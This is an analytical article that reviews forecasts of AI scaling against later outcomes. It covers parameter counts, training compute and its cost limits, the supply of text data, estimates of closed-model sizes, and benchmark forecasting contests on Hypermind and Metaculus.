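*Trillions of Parameters*, a 2021 year-end article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also saw "no end in sight" to the growth in parameter counts. It repeated a rumour, which OpenAI's chief executive later denied, that GPT-3's successor would have 100 trillion parameters. The article listed obstacles, including a shortage of good text and the energy used in training, and noted that models with at most hundreds of billions of parameters still led the language benchmarks.

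### What the crowd on Metaculus expected

Forecasters on Metaculus were more cautious. Metaculus' *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)* (2020) was open to forecasts from July 2020 to July 2021, including when Huang spoke. The crowd's median was about 3.6 trillion parameters, and the middle half of its distribution ran from 1.4 trillion to 8.9 trillion. The crowd gave only a 2.4% chance of more than 50 trillion.

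The later question, by RyanBeck, opened in December 2022 and closed with an estimate of 1.77 trillion, about half the earlier median but still inside the earlier middle half. Forecasters could update it until January 2025, almost two years after GPT-4's release, so the final figure probably reflects leaks and outside estimates more than foresight. Both questions resolved as ambiguous because there was no official figure. If the outside estimates are right, the crowd of 2020 and 2021 guessed about twice the true size, which is a good result for a forecast made two years ahead in a field where careful trend lines disagreed by factors of thousands. The wide spread, with the top of the middle half six times the bottom, was also sensible.

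Metaculus users gave a 90% chance that someone would train a 100-trillion-parameter model before 2026. The question, written by Matthew_Barnett, resolved to yes on 28 March 2022, which seems at first to vindicate NVIDIA. Metaculus does not name the model that triggered the resolution, but at least one project had already reported work at that scale. *Persia* (2021), by a team from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, its US arm and ETH Zurich, describes a system for training recommender models, which choose the videos or products to show each user. The team tested it with up to 100 trillion parameters.

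A large recommender's parameter count has little to do with the capabilities that matter for foundation models. Most of its parameters sit in lookup tables, with a row of numbers for each user and each item, and the model reads only a few rows to make a prediction. Adding users and items makes the model larger but doesn't help it write or reason. According to *Persia*, recommenders had grown from 1 billion parameters at Google in 2016 to 12 trillion at Facebook, at a time when the largest dense language models had about half a trillion.

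Developers could also add parameters to language models without a matching increase in compute. *M6-10T* (2021) reports training a model with 10 trillion parameters on 512 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) in 10 days. Even if each chip had sustained 163 trillion operations per second, a speed that researchers had reached on NVIDIA's best chips, the run would have used about 7 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than a quarter of GPT-3's compute, for a model with 57 times as many parameters. Huang's forecast of multi-trillion-parameter models by 2022 came true early, but only for models that used a small fraction of their parameters at a time.

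Metaculus opened the narrower question on dense models in January 2023. The forecast later fell from 28% to 15%. The deadline passed on 1 January 2026 with no such model known, so the question probably resolves to no.

Even 15% was too high, given what such a model would cost. In early 2022, Lohn and Musser used Kaplan and colleagues' formula to estimate that training a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would require 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion. Their figures correspond to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues' law implies roughly 10³⁰ FLOP, which would cost about $5 trillion at the same prices. Training on far too little text would have been cheaper. Under the law, the optimum is about 20 tokens per parameter, but the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025, would have been enough to train the model on only about 830 billion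 tokens, or one token for every 120 parameters.

### Growth in computing power

Compute is a better quantity to extrapolate than parameter count, because developers have a stronger reason to keep increasing it. If the best ratio of parameters to data changes, parameter counts can stop growing, but more compute still helps. However, the early forecasts of compute were also wrong.

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI examined 15 AI systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In January 2019, Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019) asked whether any training run would reach about 6 × 10²³ operations by the end of that year. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the record should have passed that mark in 2018. Forecasters put the chance at 70%, but the question resolved to no. GPT-3 was released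 five months after the deadline and used only half that many operations.

Sevilla and colleagues collected a much larger sample of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. They estimated each system's training compute and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly as fast as computer chips improved. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months for ordinary systems. A separate group of very expensive models, beginning with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, used about 100 times more compute, but their compute seemed to grow more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months.

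Forecasting the frontier in 2022 meant choosing which of these trends to extend. The slower one was based on only 16 models, though it seemed the natural choice because they were the largest. The researchers had first picked this group by intuition and justified it afterwards with a statistical threshold. They warned that the slowdown might be noise. Among record-setting models alone, they found that growth had been equally fast before and after September 2015.

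Actual growth was closer to the faster trend. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether anyone would train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, the largest known model was Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimated had used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in training. The table extends each trend from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 to July 2025.

| Trend | Doubling time | Implied largest run in July 2025 (FLOP) |
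|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez (2018) | 3.4 months | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary systems | 5.7 months | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | 9.9 months | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Alex Lyzhov (2021), for 2018 to 2020 | over 24 months | under 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Estimate for Grok 4 | – | 5 × 10²⁶ |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute doubled about every 5.8 months. This is also close to the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI assumed when it projected 10²⁶ FLOP for 2024. The near-perfect match is partly luck, because the comparison depends on only two models and an outside estimate. But the figures in the neighbouring rows are off by factors of about 20 and 200, far more than any plausible error in the Grok 4 estimate. If the pace continued, the record would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2026, well before RAND's deadline.

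The faster of Sevilla and colleagues' trends proved accurate and the OpenAI trend did not, even though both extrapolated from past data in the same way. The larger sample probably helped. A 3.4-month doubling time also implies more than 11-fold growth a year, which nobody can afford for long.

### The cost ceiling

Lohn and Musser, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated how long anyone could keep paying for growing amounts of computing power. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Renting Google's AI chips cost about $450 per petaFLOPS-day, assuming the chips always ran at full speed. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, so its training would have cost about $1.65 million, although they considered $4.6 million more realistic. They deliberately chose low prices to avoid exaggerating the problem.

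They then extended the 3.4-month trend and converted each point into dollars.

| Date on the trend line | Cost of the largest training run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million | – |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as the same share of today's economy |
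| June 2026 | The entire US GDP | – |

Cheaper computing hardly changed the dates. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, the cost would pass US GDP in November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. The supply of chips set a similar limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year, and that by December 2025 a single model on the trend line would need all the world's data-centre chips for three years. If they had undercounted the chips by a factor of ten, the date would have moved by only a year. Such arguments tolerate large errors in the estimated supply because exponential growth this steep makes up the difference in a few doublings.

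They thought a third obstacle was arguably the main one for larger models. The biggest models no longer fit on one chip, so developers have to split them up and pass results between chips. Megatron-Turing NLG ran as eight copies, each spread over 280 GPUs. As the number of chips grows, each spends more of its time waiting for the others.

Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend line implied for its release date, and by July 2025 the line implied roughly 1,000 times the compute of the largest known training run.

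Lohn and Musser's broader expectation has held up less well. They thought future progress would rely far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute. According to a later CSET brief, *Summary of Scaling AI*, compute for the largest models was climbing more slowly than in the 2010s, and demand for such models seemed to be slowing. Growth did slow compared with the 3.4-month trend, but Grok 4 still used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. At Lohn and Musser's price of $450 a unit, its training would have cost about $2.6 billion. In 2022, they had described $2 billion as very expensive but within a nation-state's reach. Three and a half years later, a private company released a model trained with that much compute, though at a lower price per operation because chips had improved.

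The cost argument is sound, but the date it gives depends almost entirely on the growth rate. If compute doubles every six months from Grok 4 and prices don't fall, the cost reaches the Apollo level of $450 billion only in spring 2029, more than four years later than on the original trend line. Someone who accepted the argument in 2022 but used the slower growth rate would have had no reason to expect cost to stop growth before 2025.

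By 2024 some analysts had come round to this view. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged that private companies the size of today's largest technology firms could pay for enormous further growth without government help. It projected growth to about a million times GPT-4's effective compute, a measure that also counts gains from better algorithms. CNAS thought this was possible within expected limits on cost and hardware, but was unsure when it would happen.

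### The supply of text

Training data could also have run short before 2025. Once scaling laws implied that each model needed much more text, several people asked whether enough existed. One early analysis, which used Hoffmann and colleagues' law, concluded that there would not be enough good text for a model larger than about 112 billion parameters, 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla.

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, turned this into a dated forecast by projecting two quantities and estimating the year in which they would meet. The first was the size of the largest training dataset, which was about 2 trillion words in October 2022 and had been doubling every 15.8 months. They projected this size both from its past growth and from expected compute, because under the scaling law the optimal dataset size grows with the square root of compute. The two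 projections agreed closely for the first few years.

The second quantity was the stock of text. For high-quality text, they started with the datasets developers already used, which were typically about half filtered web text, with the rest mostly books, scientific papers, news and code. They estimated how much text existed in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a complete high-quality dataset. This gave a stock of about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion. They expected it to grow by only 4% to 5% a year, in line with the world economy.

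A simple calculation roughly reproduces the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality text would run out between 2023 and 2027, and probably before 2026. If a dataset of 2 trillion words doubles every 15.8 months, it reaches 9 trillion after 34 months, in August 2025. It reaches the low estimate of the stock in May 2024 and the high estimate in November 2026.

They were much less certain about the amount of text of any quality. Their five methods, which included counting internet users and estimating all recorded speech, gave a combined range of about 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. They thought a single rich company such as Google could probably obtain about 100 trillion, and that reaching the upper figures would require something like recording everyone's phone calls. On current trends, this larger stock would run out between 2030 and 2050.

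Datasets did grow about as fast as they projected, or somewhat faster. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. At the usual rate of about three English words to four tokens, that is around 11 trillion words, already above the central estimate of the high-quality stock. In April 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, or about 27 trillion words, which is well above even the high estimate. (Qwen3's data covered more than 100 languages and included text written by other models.)

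So the projection of demand was good, and the estimate of supply was too low. Training did not stall when datasets passed 9 trillion words, because the line between high-quality text and the rest of the web was never fixed. Villalobos and colleagues had acknowledged that they could be wrong if developers found automatic ways to extract good text from poor sources. They also noted that models could generate an almost unlimited supply of text, though they did not know how useful it would be. They wrote that growth might slow unless data efficiency improved or new sources appeared.

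The forecast left far more room for growth in image datasets. The largest had about 3 billion images, while the internet held trillions, and Villalobos and colleagues did not expect a shortage before 2030. Their paper gives a median estimate of 4.36 trillion images but a range that begins at 8.11 trillion, so one of the figures must be a misprint. By either figure, the stock was more than 1,000 times larger than any dataset in use, so forecasters had no reason to expect that a shortage of images would keep models from becoming multimodal by 2024.

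In a 2024 revision of the paper, the researchers expected training datasets to match the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. This pushed the forecast for high-quality text about three years later, within two years of its publication, and most of the new range is still ahead.

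## How large the models of 2023 to 2026 turned out to be

For well over a year after GPT-4, the best models seem to have become much smaller, although most forecasters who extrapolated model size had assumed they would keep getting larger. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion total parameters, while two leading models of late 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had about 200 billion and 400 billion. The developers have not confirmed any of these figures.

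On these figures, GPT-4 was 10.3 times larger than GPT-3 and came out 33 months later, so size grew about 2.3-fold a year. Another 21 months at that rate, up to December 2024, would have multiplied GPT-4's size by 10.3^(21/33), or about 4.4, to about 8 trillion parameters. (Erdil wrote "close to 10 trillion", but also "around 4 times bigger than GPT-4", which would be about 7 trillion.) GPT-4o was about 40 times smaller than the trend implied, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 20 times smaller, even though this trend was much slower than the one NVIDIA had extrapolated.

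The sizes of some dense models are public, including Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Erdil notes that both of these models beat the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

### Inferring a hidden size from speed and price

Anyone can measure how fast a commercial model writes and look up what it costs. Both depend on its size. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and carry out about two operations for each one. For a dense model on a single chip, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives this formula:

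time per token = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

- N is the number of parameters, and p is the number of bytes each one takes up.
- B is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, and C is the number of operations it can do per second.
- b is the number of requests the chip handles at once.

The chip reads and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long it takes. The cost per token is this time multiplied by the chip's rental price and divided by b, since all the requests share one reading of the parameters. Large models need several chips, so Erdil's full calculation also includes the time the chips spend exchanging results.

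His estimate for GPT-4o went as follows:

1. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, reached about 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30. The original GPT-4 cost $60.
2. Erdil assumed that an H200, an NVIDIA chip, costs $3 an hour, and calculated the lowest cost of running GPT-4 at each speed.
3. He repeated this for imaginary scaled-down versions of GPT-4.
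4. He looked for a version that could comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second and leave OpenAI a plausible profit. It was about an eighth of GPT-4's size.

An eighth of 1.8 trillion is 225 billion, which Erdil rounded to 200 billion. He warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 billion to 400 billion.

The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size is weaker. Anthropic served it at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens, and Erdil thought a very efficient operator might just break even running the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. His main reason for concluding that Sonnet was smaller than GPT-4 was that he expected Anthropic to charge well above cost.

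### How well the method works

Llama 3.1 405B can serve as a check because Meta published its size. In Erdil's 2025 calculation, an efficient operator runs it on eight H100 chips at $2 an hour each and serves 58 requests at once, at 61 tokens per second each. This produces about 12.7 million tokens an hour for $16, or $1.26 per million (Erdil gives $1.31, calculated before rounding). For GPT-4 at the same speed, he calculates a cost of $4.53 per million. OpenAI charged 13 times that for the original GPT-4, so price alone is a poor guide to size.

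Speed is more informative. Erdil found that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of a dense model's size. One company ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 400 tokens per second, so this rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for Llama 3.1 405B. He reports that both figures were consistent with the speeds of leading providers. The rule also works fairly well for estimating size from speed. The fastest provider of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on NVIDIA chips reached about 150 tokens per second, which implies 57 billion parameters, about 19% too low.

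But this check uses dense models of similar design, and GPT-4o's design is unknown. If GPT-4o is dense, the square-root rule implies roughly 60 billion to 130 billion parameters. Erdil's estimate of 200 billion assumes that GPT-4o is a scaled-down GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Erdil calculates that an operator could run it at 116 tokens per second for $1.10 per million tokens. GPT-4o's speed and price are therefore compatible with a total size well outside his factor-of-two margin.

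Two common ways of speeding up a model can also make the method underestimate its size. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. Erdil calculates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at similar cost. Under the square-root rule, an observer who didn't know about it would think the model was a quarter of its real size. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, so a chip reads 400 billion 8-bit parameters as quickly as 200 billion 16-bit ones.

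A newer method estimates a model's size from how well it answers questions about obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions, mostly about such facts. A model can't work out the year a small museum opened, so it has to store the answer, which takes parameters. Among 93 models of known size, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. The method suits mixture-of-experts models because scores follow total size more closely than active size. The estimates are rough, with a 90% interval that extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction.

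GPT-4 scored 68.6% on the facts test and GPT-4o scored 65.4%, which correspond to about 630 billion and 390 billion parameters on Li's line. Erdil's figures for both models are inside the 90% intervals, but his estimates make GPT-4 nine times as large as GPT-4o, while those from the test make it only 1.6 times as large. OpenAI's main model probably shrank, since it became much faster and cheaper, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

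### Why developers made smaller models

Erdil's main explanation is demand. Until early 2023, developers tried to get the most capability out of a given amount of training compute. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, so many people used the models that running them became a large part of the cost. Developers then had reason to train a smaller model on more text than is optimal under the scaling laws.

Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model half that size would reach the same loss if trained on about 3.65 trillion tokens. Running a model takes a third as many operations per token as training it. Suppose a developer rents H100 chips at $2 an hour, runs them at 40% of their top speed, and expects users to generate 10 trillion tokens.

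| Cost | 70 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $0.82 million | $1.06 million |
| Generating 10 trillion tokens | $1.94 million | $0.97 million |
| Total | $2.76 million | $2.04 million |

The smaller model costs 30% more to train but 26% less overall. It becomes cheaper once users have generated about 2.5 trillion tokens. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) did this analysis in full in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* and concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule implies. They trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimate the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios. A much smaller model may therefore need more text than the formulas predict.

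Erdil also thought that developers were using distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, for instance on text the larger one has written. He believed both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably been made this way. He seems to have been wrong about Sonnet. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training.

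Another cause was the move from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law to Hoffmann and colleagues', under which the best model for a given amount of compute is smaller and trained on more data. This can explain only part of the change. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4o with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice as much as GPT-4. At the newer law's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the best dense model for that compute would have about 560 billion parameters. If GPT-4o really had 200 billion, it was much smaller than this optimum.

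Reasoning models gave developers another reason to want speed. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees, then at 60 tokens per second it shows the user only five or six tokens a second. Finally, developers had begun to train on synthetic data, which is text that other models generate. By spending extra compute on better training text, they can improve a model without making it larger. Erdil noted that not all companies had fully adopted reasoning models and synthetic data by the end of 2024, so these probably contributed less to the shrinkage than demand did.

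### How small a capable model can be

The 2025 edition of the Stanford AI Index tracked the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, an exam benchmark. In 2022 it was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and in 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction. But that starting point is too high, because the much smaller Chinchilla also passed 60% in 2022. Measured from Chinchilla, the reduction is about 18-fold, still very large for two years.

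The trend has continued on harder tests. The German company Aleph Alpha released Kolibri-1 in October 2026. The model has 78.1 billion parameters and uses 3.46 billion of them for each token. DemandSphere's model tracker lists its score on the GPQA Diamond science questions as 84.3%. The best result of 2024 was 87.7%.

Li found that, among models of equal size, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2 percentage points a month, while scores on his questions about obscure facts barely changed between 2023 and 2026. A small model can therefore match an older, larger one in reasoning but still store far fewer facts, which gives developers a reason to keep building large models.

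### The return to larger models

Erdil did not expect the shrinkage to last. The change of scaling law could happen only once, demand was unlikely to jump so suddenly again, and better chips would make large models cheaper to run. He also argued that larger models make better use of long reasoning. In December 2024, he made two forecasts:

- He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, probably due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.
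- He gave a 60% chance that the size of frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, fits the first forecast. OpenAI called it its largest model and charged $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training it took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was probably larger than GPT-4, but OpenAI published no parameter count to confirm this.

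For other closed models, Li's estimates are the most systematic available.

| Model | Estimated total parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Grok 3 | 2.1 trillion | 0.6 to 6.6 trillion |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
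| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 0.8 trillion | 0.3 to 2.7 trillion |

Even these wide intervals may be too narrow. The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran the analysis and found that Li's code had raised negative scores to zero, which made small models look better than they were, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. With both problems fixed, the estimate fell to 1.5 trillion. They did not trust that number either, and presented it to show how fragile the method was. Li then changed the scoring and removed 89 questions, which led to the current estimate of 4.7 trillion. Only two of the models used to fit his line have a trillion parameters or more, so the highest estimates are mostly extrapolation. Estimates for Claude models are probably too low, because they often decline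 to answer when unsure.

This evidence is not enough to score Erdil's first forecast properly. Of the four models in the table from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1), three have central estimates above 1.8 trillion parameters, but all four intervals include that figure. All four also scored higher than GPT-4 on Li's test, which favours the forecast. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are evidence against it. The largest in Li's sample, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters. The forecast was probably right about the leading closed models and wrong about open ones. Erdil's 80% gets a Brier penalty of 0.04 if the forecast was right and 0.64 if it was wrong.

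Open-weight models passed the estimated size of GPT-4 in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese guide to how Moonshot trained the model. The guide also reports that Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters in total, within days of K3's release.

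Mistral followed in October 2026 by releasing the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 NVIDIA chips, and that 49 billion of its parameters are active. DemandSphere, citing Mistral's announcement, gives the active count as 52 billion.

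| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | 123 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 to 52 billion |

A forecaster who predicted in mid-2024 that open models would grow would have been right only about total parameters, because the number used for each token fell. Mistral Large 4 has eight times as many parameters as Mistral Large 2 but uses less than half as many for each token. Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B and uses about a quarter as many for each token.

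Total size is still far below the old trend. At the rate of growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the largest models would have reached about 30 trillion parameters by July 2026, more than ten times the size of Kimi K3. Omdia's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), published two months before Kimi K3 came out, put growth in the largest models since 2021 at only about 5% a year. That figure makes sense only if it starts from one of the sparse models of 2021 that already had more than a trillion parameters. Growth from NVIDIA's dense Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, to Kimi K3 averaged about 42% a year.

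Erdil's second forecast, which runs until about 2028, requires model sizes to grow less than tenfold over three years, or less than 2.15 times a year. Open-weight models have been growing somewhat faster, at about 2.5 times a year from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3, but they started well below GPT-4's size. If the closed models of 2025 had around 2 trillion parameters, a frontier model would have to reach about 20 trillion, seven times the size of Kimi K3, for the forecast to fail.

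Cost makes that unlikely, though far from impossible. Erdil estimated that a model with around 100 trillion parameters, the size NVIDIA had predicted for 2023, would cost users about $3,000 per million output tokens and generate only 10 to 20 tokens per second. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters that spends longer on reasoning.

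## Forecasting contests and prediction platforms

Forecasters can predict benchmark scores using scaling laws and past trends, and can also guess at methods not yet invented. From 2019, several organisers paid people to make such forecasts as probability distributions with fixed deadlines. Their records show how far the typical forecast missed and whether forecasters were too confident or not confident enough.

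### The Hypermind contest of 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters under a proper scoring rule. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's group had created two of them, MMLU and MATH. The other two were Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video, and CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, which tests whether it can still identify pictures altered to fool it.

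Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, split across the four dates. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, which gave forecasters little financial incentive to spend days on research.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

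The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals. Progress on CIFAR-10, the robustness benchmark, was slower than the crowd expected. Steinhardt found this worrying because robustness matters for safety and this was the only one of the four benchmarks to fall short, though a single benchmark is weak evidence for a general pattern.

The best MATH score at the time of the forecasts was 6.9%, but forecasters expected models to solve more than half of the problems by 2025. This surprised Steinhardt, who was not sure the top of his own range would have included 50%.

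| 30 June | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6%, or 84.3% with code tools |
| 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The entries for 2024 and 2025 are lower bounds, since a record cannot fall. The 84.3% comes from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs, and people involved with the benchmark disagreed about whether to count it. Competition rules ban calculators, and a program can solve some problems by trying a thousand options. The 94.8% was the record on 1 January 2025. Whether or not the 84.3% counts, AI systems had passed the crowd's 2025 figure by June 2023.

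The size of the first-year error was partly an accident of timing. Google released Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, though the later forecasts would still have been wrong.

Hypermind's software may also have made the forecasts look worse than they were. It limited the standard deviation participants could enter, so some could not make their intervals as wide as they wanted. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his entries, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. On MATH, he had not used all the width available, and he was 90% sure the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

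Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the 2026 MATH score using a tool that didn't limit their choice of interval. Minerva's 2022 score was at about their 75th percentile for 2026, so they had given only about a 25% chance of getting that far within five years. The limit therefore doesn't explain the miss on MATH, though it could explain the one on MMLU.

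### Steinhardt's own forecasts and his reasons

On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for the June 2023 scores. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that he slightly overestimated the MATH result of 69.6%, which was at his 41st percentile, and slightly underestimated the MMLU result of 86.4%, which was at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd made almost the same forecasts on the same day and did a little better.

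Hypermind's participants had until 14 August, four weeks longer, and did worse on MMLU. Their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt made his forecast, and he noted then that this looked too low. Minerva was better at scientific subjects and Chinchilla at others, so combining the two would have given 74.2%. The actual result was far outside Hypermind's distribution. But on MATH, Hypermind beat both Steinhardt and Metaculus, with a narrower distribution that still included the result.

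Two good forecasts could easily be luck, but Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so he could compare the sources of improvement he had expected with those that seemed to have mattered. The new MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on mathematics.

| Source of improvement on MATH | Steinhardt's guess in 2022 | His estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among many sampled answers | 8 points, up to 25 | none that counted |
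| Fine-tuning on more mathematics | 5 points | −1 point |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5 points, up to 10 | 8 points |
| A better balance of size and training data | 4 points, if it happened | 4 points |
| A larger model | about 2 points, if it happened | 5 points |
| More data in pre-training | overlooked | 2 points |

Steinhardt had found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points, and he counts the actual gain as 18, although the gap between the two records is 19.3. OpenAI did find a better way to choose among sampled answers, which added about 10 points, but it had trained that system on data that the contest rules excluded. The gain in step-by-step reasoning probably came from training GPT-4 on its own correct solutions, while Steinhardt had mostly been thinking of better prompts.

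Steinhardt rates his reasoning as "good but not great", which seems fair, although the estimates for 2023 are also guesses because nobody had measured the separate contributions. He based the 8 points on an earlier experiment in which a similar technique had raised scores on grade-school mathematics from 74% to 82%. His total was close because several errors of a few points cancelled out. On MMLU, he expected most of the gain to come from general improvements to language models, and GPT-4 set the record without any training aimed at the test.

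Steinhardt's method is still worth copying. He listed every source of improvement he could think of, assumed that only some would work out, and left room for sources he had missed. He mainly regretted forgetting about larger datasets and not considering that a new model could be worse than the old one in some respects. GPT-4, for example, was trained on a smaller amount of specialised mathematics.

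### Metaculus forecasts for the end of 2024

Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score on the same benchmark by 1 January 2025. The best score was 94.8%, and the crowd's closing forecast was 95%. This close match means little because the 76 forecasters could update their predictions until the deadline.

The August 2023 forecast is a fairer test. Its median was 88.9%, about 6 points too low with 17 months to go. The table compares this and other MATH forecasts, including one from AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with the 94.8% result.

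| Forecast | When made | Median | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd, for June 2025 | August to September 2021 | 52% | at least 43 points |
| Steinhardt, for 2024 | mid-2022 | 80.7% | 14 points |
| XPT's AI experts, for 2024 | about October 2022 | 80% | 15 points |
| Metaculus crowd, for the end of 2024 | August 2023 | 88.9% | 6 points |

Forecasts improved as the date approached, but most of the improvement came in a single step between 2021 and mid-2022, the period in which Minerva appeared. The later forecasters had seen scores on the benchmark rise, so they may not have been more skilled than the Hypermind crowd.

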